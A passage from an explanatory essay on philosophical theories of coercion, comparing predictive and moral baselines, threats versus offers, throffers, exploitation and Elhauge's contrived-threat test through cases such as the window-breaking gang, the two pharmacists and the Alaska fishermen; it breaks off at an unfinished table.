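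The test also classifies the gang correctly for the same reason that, in Stevens's view, it misclassifies the magistrate. Both propose to hold back a penalty in return for something, and both recipients would be better off if the penalty were subtracted. The magistrate is entitled to impose a fine and the gang isn't entitled to break windows, but a non-moral test can't use that difference. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* mentions doubts about whether a fully non-moral account of coercion is possible, and these two cases are a good reason to share those doubts.

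### Rewarding a reputation for harm

Under the predictive baselines, the gang's demand counts as an offer because the gang is so reliable. Let q be the probability that it would have broken the window this Friday without the proposal. The shopkeeper's baseline is then −200q. Refusing leaves him at −200, which is 200(1 − q) below the baseline. That gap is 200 if the gang had no plans to break anything, 50 if it breaks the window three weeks in four, and zero if it never misses a Friday, which makes the demand an offer instead of a threat. Once q is above one quarter, paying the 50 leaves him better off than the baseline.

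So the more often the gang does harm, the less its demand counts as a threat. If the law punished threats and allowed offers, a gang would have a reason to break windows for a few weeks before demanding money. Elhauge's test, whose baseline is what would happen if no threat were possible, is one way to detect this tactic. If we base the prediction on the record of gangs in general, a new gang can even benefit from windows that its rivals broke.

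Stevens describes a robber who gets the same benefit much faster. The robber holds a gun to a traveller's head and says he is going to kill her. Some time later, with the gun still at her head, he says "your money or your life." She now expects to die, so the proposal improves her prospects and is an offer by Stevens's test. Stevens imagines the robber pleading that he only increased her options from one to two, and says this does not excuse him.

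Defenders of a predictive baseline can still say that the robber wronged the traveller when he put a gun to her head and deserves blame for that, whatever we call his later proposal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about employers who keep workers from reaching better jobs and then offer them a pittance. Any coercion lies in what keeps the workers there, not in the offer. This reply also explains why the shopkeeper may welcome the gang's proposal. A ban on the proposal alone would leave him with a broken window, so he needs someone to stop the gang from breaking it.

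But in a week when the shopkeeper pays, the gang breaks nothing, so the defender has to find some other wrong that explains why it should give back his 50. The windows it broke on earlier Fridays will usually provide one, since he paid because he remembered them. The reply is much weaker if the gang has never broken a window but was certainly going to start this week. Its demand is still an offer on this baseline, because without it the shopkeeper would have lost his window. Once he pays, the only separate wrong left to blame the gang for is a plan it didn't carry out.

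## Baselines taken from what people are owed

What the proposer owes the recipient fixes a moral baseline, so the gang's habits and plans don't affect it. The gang owes it to the shopkeeper not to break his window, whether it was going to break it every Friday, for the first time this week, or not at all. His baseline is therefore 0, refusing leaves him at −200, and the demand is a threat. A moral baseline also makes it easier to handle the magistrate case, which caused trouble for Frankfurt's subtraction test. If the offender is guilty, the magistrate doesn't owe her a waiver, so a fine leaves her at her baseline and his proposal to drop it is an offer. If she is innocent, the proposal is a threat. The village baker owes nobody a loaf at the old price, so he isn't threatening anyone by charging 6.

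### Wertheimer's two requirements

Alan Wertheimer developed one of the most influential theories of this kind in his 1987 book *Coercion*. His "two-pronged" theory is that P coerces Q only if P's proposal is wrongful and Q is entitled to give in to it.

Kiener explains that, on views like this, a proposal is wrongful if carrying it out would wrong the recipient, that is, leave her below the moral baseline. An employer who says "Sleep with me or I will fire you" makes a wrongful proposal, but one who says "Fulfil your duties at work or I will fire you" does not, although the employee stands to lose the same job. Some theorists require only that the threatened act be of a kind that normally wrongs people. Others add that a legitimate act can become illegitimate when the proposer ties it to the wrong demand, as in blackmail.

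The requirement that Q be entitled to give in rules out cases where the demand is much worse than the threat. In Kiener's examples, a person isn't entitled to kill someone to save her flowers from being trampled, but she may be entitled to damage a car to avoid losing an arm.

This requirement depends on how the choice affects other people, which a, b and n leave out. A fanatical gardener might prefer a stranger's death to the loss of her flowers, which would put a above b. But a and b measure only how good the outcomes are for her, not the harm to the stranger. So Wertheimer needs two moral judgments, one about what the threatener owes the gardener and one about what she may do to other people to protect herself.

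### Three tests for the baseline

Wertheimer didn't think the moral baseline was always the right one. According to *Coercion and coercive offers*, the handout on his work, he described two tests alongside the statistical one. The moral test compares the proposal with what morality requires, and the phenomenological test depends on how the recipient sees or feels it. If Nozick's drowning swimmer had given up hope, he would probably see the boatman's demand for $10,000 as an offer, but if he thought the approaching boat was already coming to save him, he might well see it as a threat.

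Wertheimer chose between the tests by asking what a claim of coercion is supposed to establish. People have different reasons for saying that they were "forced" to do something. A football coach may mean that a risky play was the only sensible choice, and someone who says that poverty forces people into the army may be drawing attention to the lack of civilian jobs. Wertheimer denied that all such claims are true under the same conditions. Facts that could invalidate a confession, such as a threat of a night in the cells, might not relieve a person of responsibility for a crime such as arson.

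Suppose the boatman has a duty to rescue the swimmer. On this view, we should compare the swimmer's situation with drowning to decide whether he should be glad the boat came, and with the rescue he was owed to decide whether he has to pay the $10,000 once he is ashore. Nozick used the recipient's preference to choose between these baselines, but a court deciding about the money has no obvious reason to consider that preference.

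The drawback is that "was it a threat?" has no answer until someone says why they are asking. In practice, the choice of baseline may be narrower than it sounds. According to the notes to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, the questions people most often ask about coercion are whether the coercer acted wrongly and whether the victim is responsible for what he did, and both seem to require a moral baseline on Wertheimer's analysis.

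### The two pharmacists

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion: The Wrong and the Bad*, uses a pair of cases based on Wertheimer's to show what a moral baseline can explain. In both, a customer who urgently needs medicine pays a pharmacist $50 for it. In the first case, a private pharmacist prepares the medicine and charges a price that is reasonable given her costs and that he can easily afford. In the second, a publicly funded pharmacist whose job is to dispense the medicine free demands the $50 as a kickback before she will hand it over.

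Suppose the medicine is worth $500 to him. Then his position is:

| Pharmacist | If he pays (a) | If he refuses (b) | What she owes him (n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | 450 | 0 | 0 |
| Corrupt | 450 | 0 | 500 |

The private pharmacist is making an offer (a > b = n) and the corrupt one is making a threat (n > a > b). Both customers face the same choice, and both pharmacists do the same thing at the counter. But only the corrupt pharmacist seems to have acted wrongly, and only her customer could demand his $50 back on the ground that she coerced him. Garnett concludes that the difference is whether the customer already had a right to the medicine.

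One could object that the cases also differ in plain facts, such as who pays the pharmacist's salary. Garnett accepts that we can always find some factual difference if we look hard enough, but he thinks these facts matter only because the customer's rights depend on them.

If public pharmacists usually hand over the medicine for free, the customer could expect to get it free, so the demand for a kickback is a threat on a predictive baseline too. The pharmacists are a problem for predictive baselines only where kickbacks are so routine that nobody gets medicine without one. There, the customers of both pharmacists would get the medicine only by paying $50, so a predictive baseline can't distinguish the two cases. The moral baseline still can, because a pharmacist doesn't acquire a right to kickbacks by always demanding them.

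Garnett adds that the right must still stand after we have weighed everything against it. If the owner of a walled garden won't let a woman climb in unless she signs a contract, he is restricting her freedom of movement, to which she has some claim, but that doesn't make the contract invalid. This condition excludes trivial cases, but it also means we must settle who has a right to what before we can say that one person coerced another.

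### Circularity and redundancy

Critics of moralised accounts say that this gets things backwards. Hale had already seen the difficulty in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923), where he asked why people call some proposals threats and others promises. He imagines a motorist who asks a man for a thousand dollars in return for taking care not to run him over when they next meet on the road. If the man doesn't pay, the motorist will "do nothing about it." Most people would call this a threat, even though the motorist is only proposing not to brake or steer. Hale thought they would call it that partly because the motorist has a duty to brake or steer.

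But he rejected duty as the definition of coercion. If coercion means threatening to break a legal duty, every legal system forbids private coercion by definition, so it is pointless to ask whether a particular one does. If it means threatening to break a moral duty, people can reason in a circle. They feel uneasy about some form of economic pressure, call it coercive because they think it unjustified, and then condemn it because it is coercive.

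The corrupt pharmacist shows how to avoid the circle. We can establish from the terms of her job, without mentioning coercion, that she owes the customer his medicine. The claim that she coerced him isn't redundant, because it adds that she should give back his $50. Someone might have thought that her breach of duty concerned only her and her employer. The reply works much less well for wage labour, where, as Zimmerman complained, the rights themselves are in dispute.

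Kiener also mentions the charge that moralised accounts reverse the correct order of explanation. An example in Scott Anderson's earlier paper, *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, shows why this is a problem. The state may stop a private group from using threats of force to make people do good works, even if the group's purposes are as noble as the state's. The natural explanation is that the group is coercing people. On a moralised account, we have to show that the group is violating their rights before we can say this.

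A defender of Wertheimer could say that people have a right not to be forced by anyone except a legitimate authority. That seems plausible, but we would then need a theory of authority before we could have a theory of coercion. Garnett, who broadly accepts the moralised account, admits that it seems to prevent coercion from serving as a foundation for moral and political theories.

### The police officer and other rightful threats

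Kiener's example of a rightful threat is a police officer who tells someone "drop the gun or I will shoot." Suppose the officer is speaking to an armed robber and is permitted to shoot if the robber keeps pointing the gun at his victim. Shooting then wouldn't wrong the robber, so on Wertheimer's theory the officer isn't coercing him, even though the officer gets his way by much the same method as the robber.

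Anderson considers three responses to this. The first is that the officer's threat is coercive because it is at least slightly wrong. Anderson replies that threatening someone for no reason is wrong, but the officer has a reason, and people don't usually think that threats made in genuine defence of others are wrong at all. The second is that the officer isn't coercing the robber, which conflicts with the long-held view that states coerce people and need a monopoly on the right to do so. Anderson therefore accepts the third, that the officer is coercing the robber and is justified in doing so.

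The tradition supports his view here. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aquinas thought that law has coercive power by its nature and that private individuals shouldn't exercise that power. Kant thought that coercion could be justified when it stops someone from hindering another person's freedom. Both views would be hard to make sense of if rightful force weren't coercion.

Garnett gives other cases that many people consider coercive, although plausibly nobody in them proposes to violate a right. A woman tells her partner, who can't imagine a worthwhile life without her, that she will leave him unless he cuts ties with his religious community. A man in extreme poverty sells a kidney for $1,000, far below its market price, to a buyer who didn't cause his poverty. A habitual drunk driver stops only because the law threatens him with a fair penalty.

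Wertheimer and the legal theorist Mitchell Berman could accept that these people are coerced in some sense, but would deny that this sense is morally important. The drunk driver, for instance, can't complain that the state has wronged him. Garnett objects that people can act badly within their rights, and that it can be bad for someone to live under another person's power. He therefore adds an axiological kind of coercion, concerned with what is bad for people, to the kind that a moral baseline identifies. This preserves the common judgment about his cases, but it leaves two concepts with the same name.

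### Disagreement about rights

Moral baselines also depend on which rights people have, and that is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's notes say that breaking a contract would presumably violate the other party's rights, but raise the question of whether breaking a promise would. Suppose a man has promised a friend a lift to the airport, and on the morning of her flight he says he will take her only if she pays him £20. He is threatening to withhold something he owes her if his promise gave her a right to the lift, but otherwise he is asking to be paid for a favour. On a predictive baseline he is making a threat either way, because she was going to get the lift.

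These disagreements matter most for property, since nearly every proposal to buy or sell something assumes that the seller is entitled to withhold it. Hale tried to avoid the disagreement by using "coercion" without any moral judgment. He argued that a government protecting property not only keeps the peace but also forces people to leave alone other people's things that they would have taken without violence. The owner can lift this prohibition for a price, so someone who pays five cents for a bag of peanuts is buying legal permission to eat them.

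The peanut buyer can easily go without or find another seller, but a worker with no property is much worse off. The law forbids him to eat other people's food, grow food on their land, or use their equipment to make something he could sell, unless they consent. They are unlikely to consent for nothing, so he has to work for one of them or starve. Hale concludes that the law of property coerces him into working for factory owners.

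Hale says the same about almost everyone else. Workers coerce employers by threatening to withhold their labour, and customers by threatening to keep their money. He didn't mean this as an accusation, since calling an act coercive is "not by any means to condemn it." He also thought that giving control of a factory to officials or a union would transfer the power to constrain people without increasing or reducing it.

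This somewhat weakens the objection about the kidney. The philosopher Matt Zwolinski, who makes it in *Are Markets Coercive?*, thinks it looks like a reductio because it extends Hale's argument from property to rights over one's own body. But Hale could agree that the person who refuses to donate is coercing the patient, and add that the person refusing is entitled to do so.

Zwolinski's other objection is harder to answer. If coercion is everywhere, the word can't pick out the arrangements that deserve criticism.

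Zwolinski thinks libertarians make the opposite mistake when they define voluntary exchange as non-coercive. They then can't use coercion to explain why competitive markets are better than monopolies, because on their view neither is coercive. In a 2026 paper summarised in the post, he proposes to identify coercion without moral judgment and then ask how much it matters. It matters less when people have alternatives, when their vital interests are safe and when power is dispersed. A company town would therefore be worrying, but a competitive market with a decent safety net often wouldn't be.

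Hale had part of this idea when he noted that an employer's threat to withhold wages is more effective the harder it is to find another job. Zwolinski adds a way to judge when that should bother us. He can criticise a company town without first deciding who is entitled to own it, though he still needs a moral judgment about which interests are vital and how many alternatives are enough. His scale is also less useful to a court, which has to decide whether the pharmacist's customer gets his $50 back, so somebody would have to choose a cut-off.

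### Power instead of a baseline

Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, explains coercion without a baseline. He argues that theorists since Nozick have needed one because they think of coercion as pressure on the recipient, which makes her options more or less attractive. Offers do this too, so these theorists need a way to tell threats from offers. Anderson looks instead at the coercer's power, and holds that people coerce when they use, or threaten to use, a power to disable or constrain others broadly. His central examples are killing, injuring, shackling and confining, because someone who can do these things to a person can stop her from doing almost anything.

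Suppose Smith tells Jones that he will smash Jones's car with a sledgehammer unless Jones pays him $50. On nearly any baseline, this is a threat. Anderson asks why Jones doesn't put the car in his garage, disarm Smith, retaliate or rely on the police. If Jones could easily and safely protect the car, we might reasonably deny that Smith had coerced him into paying. If he can't, the reason is often that Smith is more powerful.

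Bluffs seem to be a counterexample, since a bluffer can coerce people without having the power he claims to have. Anderson replies that bluffers rely on what similar people have done in the past when someone defied them. If too many people bluffed, nobody would believe them.

The police officer is not a problem for this account. He and the robber both use the power to shoot people, so both are coercing, and whether either is justified is a separate question. Anderson also distinguishes between finding a man in a deep hole and pushing him into it. Someone who merely finds him and demands a high price for a rope may be exploiting him, but isn't normally using power in the way that concerns Anderson. The same presumably applies to the boatman and the swimmer.

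Anderson has more difficulty with ransom. A kidnapper has power over his hostage but not over the people who pay. If they are acting as the hostage's agents, Anderson says, we need only say that the kidnapper is coercing the hostage. Anderson thinks the kidnapper can also coerce people who are obliged to protect her, such as her parents. But he is willing to deny that the kidnapper coerces people who pay only out of affection, because he thinks that otherwise anyone who feels compelled to stop something could claim to have been coerced. He mentions the owners of a rabbit called Toby, who announced online that they would cook him unless people sent them $50,000. Anderson seems right about Toby, but it is strange to say that a kidnapper hasn't coerced a man who pays to save a friend.

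The two pharmacists are also awkward for Anderson, because both have the same power over a customer who can't get the medicine anywhere else. He could say that the corrupt one is using an official position for her own ends, which he regards as a use of power suited to coercion. But he concedes that we may need a normative judgment to tell whether an official is using her powers arbitrarily, and that the law has to define contractual duress. So he can explain without a moral standard what the officer and the robber have in common, but he probably needs one to say why only one customer should get his money back.

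### Several kinds of coercion claim

Berman argued in 2002 that theorists shouldn't expect one account of coercion to serve every purpose. As Kiener presents Berman's view, we need to distinguish at least between threats that wrongfully interfere with someone, threats that reduce his blame for what he did, and threats that invalidate his consent.

Kiener illustrates the difference with a threat to break someone's window. The threat may be a wrongful interference whatever the demand. If the demand is to kill somebody, the threat does nothing to excuse the killing. The threat may also be too minor to invalidate a contract, because the victim may have had another way to avoid giving in or could have claimed compensation for the window. Wertheimer's requirement that the victim be entitled to give in is easiest to understand as a condition for excusing the victim, and it seems less relevant to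 whether the threatener did anything wrong.

Berman thinks some conditions apply to one kind of claim and not to another. A threat can't excuse what someone did unless he did it because of the threat, but it can wrong him even if he defies it. Ferzan, another legal theorist whom Kiener discusses, thinks the conditions are the same in every context and differ only in how demanding they are.

Berman can explain why a threat is coercive for one purpose and not for another, but his approach doesn't by itself remove the need for a moral baseline. He uses one himself, so the police officer's order still wouldn't count as wrongful interference. Anderson is sympathetic to the idea that claims about coercion depend on context, though he considers his own account more fundamental. He could say that Berman's list omits a purpose, identifying the methods that states use and forbid to everyone else. Someone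 who asks whether the officer coerced the robber would then have to specify whether she is asking if the officer wronged the robber or if he used a kind of force that private citizens normally may not use.

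## Offers that coerce, mixed proposals and exploitation

Many theorists who disagree about where to set the baseline still agree that a proposal can't coerce its recipient if refusing it leaves her at her baseline. Stevens rejects this. He points out that three common claims can't all be true: that coercing someone requires a threat, that some offers coerce, and that no proposal is both a threat and an offer. Wertheimer accepts the first claim and so denies that offers coerce. Stevens rejects the first claim because he thinks Nozick's slave owner coerces the slave with an offer.

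The slave owner's case is easier than some, though, because he falls short of a moral baseline. It is harder to say whether someone can coerce a person if he owes them nothing and didn't cause their troubles.

### Zimmerman's conditions

Zimmerman agrees about the slave owner, because the slave would much rather start from a different situation. But most people who receive offers would also much rather start from a different situation. In an example from Jonathan Pugh's *Coercion and the Neurocorrective Offer* (2018), a man selling old CDs for £5 would much prefer to sell them for £1 million, but a buyer who pays the £5 isn't coercing him.

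Zimmerman therefore adds two conditions. The better situation must be feasible, given the history, technology and economy of the time, and the proposer must be actively preventing the recipient from being in it. A large loss to the proposer can make the better situation unfeasible if he is merely failing to provide it, but not if he is preventing it. Freeing the slave is still feasible, even though the owner would lose a great deal.

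To show why prevention matters, Zimmerman imagines a factory owner who kidnaps a man and abandons him on an island where all the jobs are bad. The next day the kidnapper offers him one of these jobs as an alternative to starving. The owner of the island's only other factory, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, makes him the same offer. If a job on the mainland is worth 100 to the man, a job on the island 20 and starvation 0, then a is 20 and b is 0 for both offers, and the man would starve without them. Zimmerman says that both owners exploit him but only the kidnapper coerces him, because only the kidnapper kept him from working on the mainland.

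Suppose someone removes the life jacket from the boat of a man who can't swim, and later demands the man's life savings for an easy rescue. Zimmerman counts this less dramatic kind of prevention as coercion too, even if the boat capsized by itself. He also thinks a trader coerces his customers if he quietly buys up all the penicillin and sells it at an outrageous price, but only exploits them if he charges that price because an accident destroyed everyone else's stock.

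Zimmerman is less sure whether the proposer must *intend* to make the recipient vulnerable. He compares two prosecutors who charge a man with trafficking heroin and then offer to accept a guilty plea to possession. The first brings the charge because she has a strong case, and only later thinks of the deal. The second has a weak case and brings the charge to scare the man into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second coerces the man, but he doesn't know whether intention is always necessary. If intention is required, his condition is that the proposer keeps the recipient out of a better situation in order to make the offer attractive.

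An editor of the journal that published Zimmerman's paper suggested a pair of cases. In one, a man steals the car that a woman needs to earn her living, and offers to return it if she does a disagreeable task. In the other, the woman stole the car from him years ago, and he takes it back and makes the same offer. He deprives her of the car both times, so a non-moral theory should treat the cases alike. Zimmerman replies that he has no firm intuition about the recovered car, and that a good theory may override a few intuitions. But it seems fairly clear that the man isn't coercing the woman who stole his car, and the obvious reason is that he owns it.

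When the prevention is wrongful, a moral baseline already gives the same verdict as Zimmerman's account. The kidnapper owes his victim a passage home, so n is 100 and his job offer is a threat. Pugh reports that Wertheimer himself thought the two accounts differed much less than they seemed to. They give different verdicts when the proposer has a right to keep the recipient where she is.

### Wage offers

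On Zimmerman's account, a wage offer is coercive if and only if workers would strongly prefer some feasible alternative and capitalists are preventing them from having it. He doesn't try to settle whether real wages meet this test. If eighteenth-century mill workers would have been better off in their villages, village life was still viable, and capitalists stopped them from returning to it, then their wages were coercive. Industry may later have made some workers better off than village life would have, before a socialist economy was possible. Those workers' wages would not have been coercive, at least compared with alternatives outside capitalism. If a humane form of socialism is feasible now and capitalists are preventing it, even good wages could be coercive.

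It is often unclear what counts as prevention. Breaking up unions plausibly does. But Zimmerman also describes workers in Youngstown, Ohio, who tried to buy a steelworks that its owner was closing. A study had found the plant essentially viable, yet the workers couldn't raise the capital. If investors merely declined to help, Zimmerman says, wage offers are at most exploitative in this respect.

A competitive market raises a further problem, because a worker who loses one employer's offer can get the same wage from another. Zimmerman concedes that the offer is coercive only if we imagine that the whole practice of offering the market wage did not exist. He adds that most of the important kinds of prevention are collective. This makes it hard to see why a café owner who pays the market wage, and has never lobbied, is coercing her waiter.

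### The lecherous millionaire

In Feinberg's best-known example, a woman's child will die without expensive surgery, and a millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a time. He didn't make the child ill or the mother poor, and we can suppose that he has no duty to pay. If she refuses, the child will die, as it would have if the millionaire had said nothing, had never existed, or had done everything he owed her. Refusing therefore leaves her at the baseline, whichever of these we use to set it (b = n). Since the millionaire hasn't prevented her from getting the surgery some other way, Zimmerman's theory implies that he exploits her without coercing her.

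Feinberg thinks the millionaire does coerce her. He compares the millionaire to a gunman who will shoot her child unless she sleeps with him, and says she would find the two men's terms equally irresistible and equally repugnant. According to Pugh, Feinberg calls an offer coercive in effect when it gives the recipient a single, unappealing way out of something she finds intolerable, and coercive in intent when the proposer makes it to force her to do what he wants.

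Feinberg adds two conditions to separate such offers from mere enticements. One of the recipient's options must be a great evil in itself, and what she is offered must be worth far more to her than what she must give up for it. A huge salary offered to someone with a good job isn't coercive, because keeping a good job isn't an evil. These conditions concern how bad b is and the gap between a and b, so Feinberg doesn't need n to explain the pressure on the mother.

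Zimmerman would object that the millionaire gives the mother an option she didn't have, while coercion reduces freedom. Feinberg calls this last assumption dogmatic. Garnett gives Feinberg some support with the case of a prisoner who is terrified of life outside. The warden says he will have her released unless she informs on other prisoners. His proposal gives her more options overall, but it is clearly coercive. Zimmerman could reply that the warden still takes away the option she cares about, staying in prison without informing, whereas the millionaire takes nothing away from the mother.

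The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Feinberg thinks the mother's consent is probably valid. He holds that consent is almost always invalid when the proposer deliberately created the recipient's vulnerability, but often valid when the vulnerability already existed. So Feinberg also thinks the cause of her need matters, but only to whether her consent is valid. Pugh points out that Feinberg doesn't explain why the cause should affect the validity of her consent but not whether the millionaire coerces her.

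### Treatment in return for release

Proposals to release prisoners in return for treatment can be throffers, Steiner's mixture of an offer and a threat (a > n > b). Suppose an official tells a sex offender that he can leave prison in four years if he agrees to be castrated, but will serve ten if he refuses. The prisoner thinks castration is about as bad as three years in prison. Accepting therefore costs him the equivalent of seven years, and refusing costs him ten. The kind of proposal depends on how long he would have served if nobody had suggested castration:

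| Years he would have served | Ordering | Kind of proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | a > b = n | Offer |
| 8 | a > n > b | Throffer |
| 5 | n > a > b | Threat |

In the throffer, the official promises to release the prisoner four years early and threatens to keep him two years longer. If the prisoner cares only about these outcomes, the threat is unnecessary, because a is above n and he would accept for the early release alone. The official might add the threat because he doesn't know how much the prisoner dreads the operation. If the threat plays no part in the prisoner's reasons for accepting, then by Nozick's conditions the official has only tried to coerce him.

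The baseline is harder to identify when a prison sentence has no fixed end. Elizabeth Shaw (2014) discusses a prisoner who will be detained for as long as the state considers him dangerous, but who may qualify for release sooner if he accepts castration. The proposal is an offer if officials judge those who refuse exactly as they would have judged them without it, but a throffer (an offer combined with a threat) if they start to treat refusal as a sign of danger. The prisoner may be unable to tell which kind of proposal he faces.

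Philosophers have argued mostly about the plain offer. A European anti-torture committee had criticised the surgical castration of sex offenders in the Czech Republic and Germany as degrading, and John McMillan (2014) examined the committee's claims in *The kindest cut?*. According to Pugh, McMillan compares the millionaire to a psychiatrist who tells an offender that he is more likely to be released if he agrees to castration. The psychiatrist didn't put him in prison and has no duty to get him out. But McMillan thinks she may be making a coercive offer if she uses his imprisonment to influence his decision.

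Wertheimer and Miller (2014), in *There are (STILL) no coercive offers*, reply with Wertheimer's moral test. They argue that if the state may justly keep the offender in prison, it isn't threatening to wrong him, so the offer doesn't invalidate his consent. They compare him to a patient who will die without surgery. She has "no choice" in the same sense, but the surgeon who offers to operate hasn't coerced her, and her consent is valid.

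The surgeon example is a good answer to the view that having only terrible alternatives makes consent impossible. Pugh argues that it doesn't work against McMillan's argument, which follows Feinberg and doesn't claim that the offender's consent is invalid. McMillan says much the same in a reply subtitled "it is still not about consent."

But McMillan has to explain what is wrong with the offer. Pugh considers the idea that it subordinates the offender's will to the state's, and objects that fines and prison sentences do this too. Pugh also discusses Lene Bomann-Larsen's suggestion that an offer can wrong an offender, even if he accepts it voluntarily, by failing to treat him as a moral equal. The state might do this by offering to treat behaviour that isn't a crime. The suggestion would rule out some offers, but it doesn't obviously rule out offering treatment for the crime he committed.

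Critics of these offers might do better with Zimmerman's theory, as Pugh suggests. The state is keeping the prisoner from being free, whereas the surgeon isn't keeping her patient from being healthy. On a non-moral theory, it doesn't matter that the prisoner's sentence is just. Whether the offer coerces then depends on the intention behind the sentence. A state that imprisons people for their crimes resembles the prosecutor with the strong case, but a judge who adds years to a sentence to make castration look attractive resembles the prosecutor with the weak case and seems to be coercing the offender. Wertheimer and Miller could agree about the judge, since nobody should get a longer sentence for that reason.

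### Payment for research, and two kinds of coercion

The same dispute arises over paying people to take part in medical research. Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, imagine a trial of a blood pressure drug in a country where most of the likely participants live on less than a dollar a day. The trial isn't excessively risky and pays about $100. The local ethics committee will approve it only if the researchers pay much less, because it considers $100 coercive.

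By Wertheimer and Miller's test the committee is wrong, because the researchers don't owe anyone $100. Millum and Garnett agree that the payment doesn't invalidate consent, but they think it can coerce people in another sense, which they call subjection. One person subjects another to his will when three things are true:

1. She does what he wants because it is her only way to avoid something she considers unacceptably bad.
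2. He got her to do it by helping to make it her only way out.
3. He isn't acting only for reasons that also move her.

A participant with no other way to feed her children meets the first condition. The researchers meet the second by making the offer, and the third because they want data and she wants money. Someone who gives a painkiller to a person in agony purely to relieve the pain doesn't subject him to a foreign will, because both want the same thing. In Garnett's version, if the giver also wants to test a new drug, the person in pain is subject to the giver's will as far as the testing goes.

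This illustrates Garnett's distinction between coercion that wrongs people and coercion that is bad for them. The two usually occur together, as in a robbery, but either can occur without the other. A customs official wrongs a rich traveller by threatening to seize his replaceable necktie unless he pays a $100 bribe, but the traveller could easily refuse, so he isn't under the official's control. The millionaire has the mother under his control, though he doesn't propose to violate her rights.

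Wertheimer and Miller ask whether the prisoner's consent is valid and whether the state has wronged him. Feinberg and McMillan are concerned with the pressure on him, which can be objectionable even if his consent is valid. On Garnett's account, a prisoner who accepts castration only to get out is subject to the state's will. A prisoner who also wants to be rid of his urges is less subject to it, because he shares some of the state's purpose. Both sides can therefore be right about the same offer, but separating their questions doesn't settle every disagreement. Zimmerman's theory is also about freedom, and he would still deny that the millionaire makes the mother less free.

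The two kinds of coercion also call for different responses. If the $100 invalidated consent, the committee would be right to block it. If it only subjects people to the researchers' will, Millum and Garnett think higher pay is often better, because it compensates participants for that harm. In their 2020 reply to critics, they add that once a payment is large enough to subject someone to the researchers' will, raising it doesn't increase her subjection. A $2 payment probably wouldn't subject anyone to their will, but only because it wouldn't get anyone out of poverty.

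Several critics objected to calling this coercion. Scott Anderson thought the label made the idea of coercion less morally serious, and Millum and Garnett concede that this part of the dispute is about how to use the word. Alex John London argued that if people have a right not to be subjected to others' wills, the two kinds of coercion are the same. Millum and Garnett reply with the example of a study that gives HIV treatment to patients who can't get it elsewhere, to compare people's genes and cells. The patients are subject to the researchers' purposes, but running the study seems clearly permissible.

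Their account applies very widely. The private pharmacist who charged a fair $50 wants money, while her customer wants to get well. If hers is the only pharmacy, he seems to be subject to her will. Garnett can say that a second pharmacy would free the customer, as he says a second acceptable job offer frees a worker. Even so, many fair sales count as coercive in this sense, so we can't infer from the coercion that the seller did anything wrong.

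### Coercion, exploitation and undue inducement

Exploiting someone is usually defined as taking unfair advantage of them. Garnett separates this from subjection with his case of the poor man who sells a kidney for $1,000. The buyer both subjects and exploits him. If the buyer paid a million dollars, the seller would have just as little choice, but it would be much harder to say that the buyer had exploited him. We identify exploitation by comparing the terms of the deal with fair terms, rather than by comparing the outcome of refusing with the baseline, so someone can gain from a deal and still be exploited.

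Undue inducement is the opposite worry, that a payment is so attractive it distorts the recipient's judgment. She overestimates a, perhaps by ignoring a risk, and accepts something worse for her than refusing. *Compensation for cures* expresses doubt that ethics committees can judge this better than participants who understand the risks. *Payment in challenge studies*, on research that deliberately infects volunteers, warns that exaggerated fears of coercion and undue inducement can lead researchers to underpay and even exploit participants.

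We can compare the cases by asking whether the recipient is below a baseline and who put her there:

| Case | Below a baseline? | Who put her there? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | Yes, if she refuses | The proposer, by making the threat | Coercion |
| Kidnapping factory owner | Yes, compared with life on the mainland | The proposer, before making the offer | Coercion and exploitation |
| Millionaire | No | Nobody; illness and poverty caused her need | Exploitation; Feinberg adds coercion |
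| $100 drug trial | No | Nobody in the trial; she was already poor | Subjection; exploitation only if the terms are unfair |
| Large fee for a risky trial | Only if she accepts and has misjudged the risk | She did, under the influence of the fee | Undue inducement |

These questions don't distinguish the millionaire from the private pharmacist. The pharmacist's offer also leaves her customer no worse off, and the customer also needs help because of bad luck. To distinguish the two, we have to judge what each asks for in return.

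## Testing whether the act would have happened without the threat

We need a view about fair terms to judge what the pharmacist or the millionaire asks for in return, and people disagree about fairness. Schelling and Elhauge instead look at the proposer's own options and ask whether he would have done what he threatens anyway, but they imagine different alternatives.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling counts a statement as a warning if the speaker had reason, just before he spoke, to do what he describes. The landowner who would call the police on a trespasser anyway passes this test. Someone making a threat has no such reason, so he must "rearrange or display his own incentives", as Schelling puts it in a phrase quoted in The Strategy Bridge's *The Threatening Space Between Napoleon and Nukes*.

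Elhauge points out that people can get around Schelling's test by rearranging their incentives before they speak. Suppose a supplier deliberately lets his costs rise until his contract loses him money, then tells the customer that he will stop delivering unless she pays more. Just before he speaks, he has a reason to stop, so by Schelling's test he is warning her.

Under Elhauge's test, a threat is contrived if the threatened act would not have happened had no threat been possible. The supplier's threat is contrived because, if he could not have made it, he would have had no reason to let his costs rise. If the act would have happened anyway, the speaker is giving an "uncontrived warning", whatever his wording or purpose. The test is only for threats to do something lawful. A court doesn't need it to condemn a threat to break a shopkeeper's window.

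A speaker can also make a contrived threat by overstating the odds. Suppose two bidders are equally likely to buy a house, and the neighbours dread one of them. The seller can warn the neighbours that the unwelcome bidder has a 50 per cent chance of getting it. If she says she will certainly sell to that bidder unless they pay her, she is threatening to raise the chance to 100 per cent.

### Why a ban helps in one case and hurts in the other

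A 1902 case illustrates Elhauge's argument. Fishermen agreed in San Francisco to work a season in Alaska for $50 each plus two cents per salmon. Once there, they refused to work unless the company raised the $50 to $100. The company had put $150,000 into a cannery and couldn't find other fishermen in time, so it agreed. The court found that the fishermen had no valid reason to stop work and refused to enforce the increase.

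Let C, M and T be the values to the company of the original contract, the modified contract and the threatened act. The value of accepting (a) is then M, and the value of refusing (b) is T. The question is whether the company's baseline, n, is C or T.

The company gave in, so it preferred M to T. The fishermen had to threaten it, so it preferred C to M. Its ranking is therefore C > M > T. The fishermen demanded M, so they preferred it to both alternatives, but we don't yet know how they ranked C and T:

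| Fishermen's ranking | If they could not threaten | Effect of a ban |
|---|---|---|
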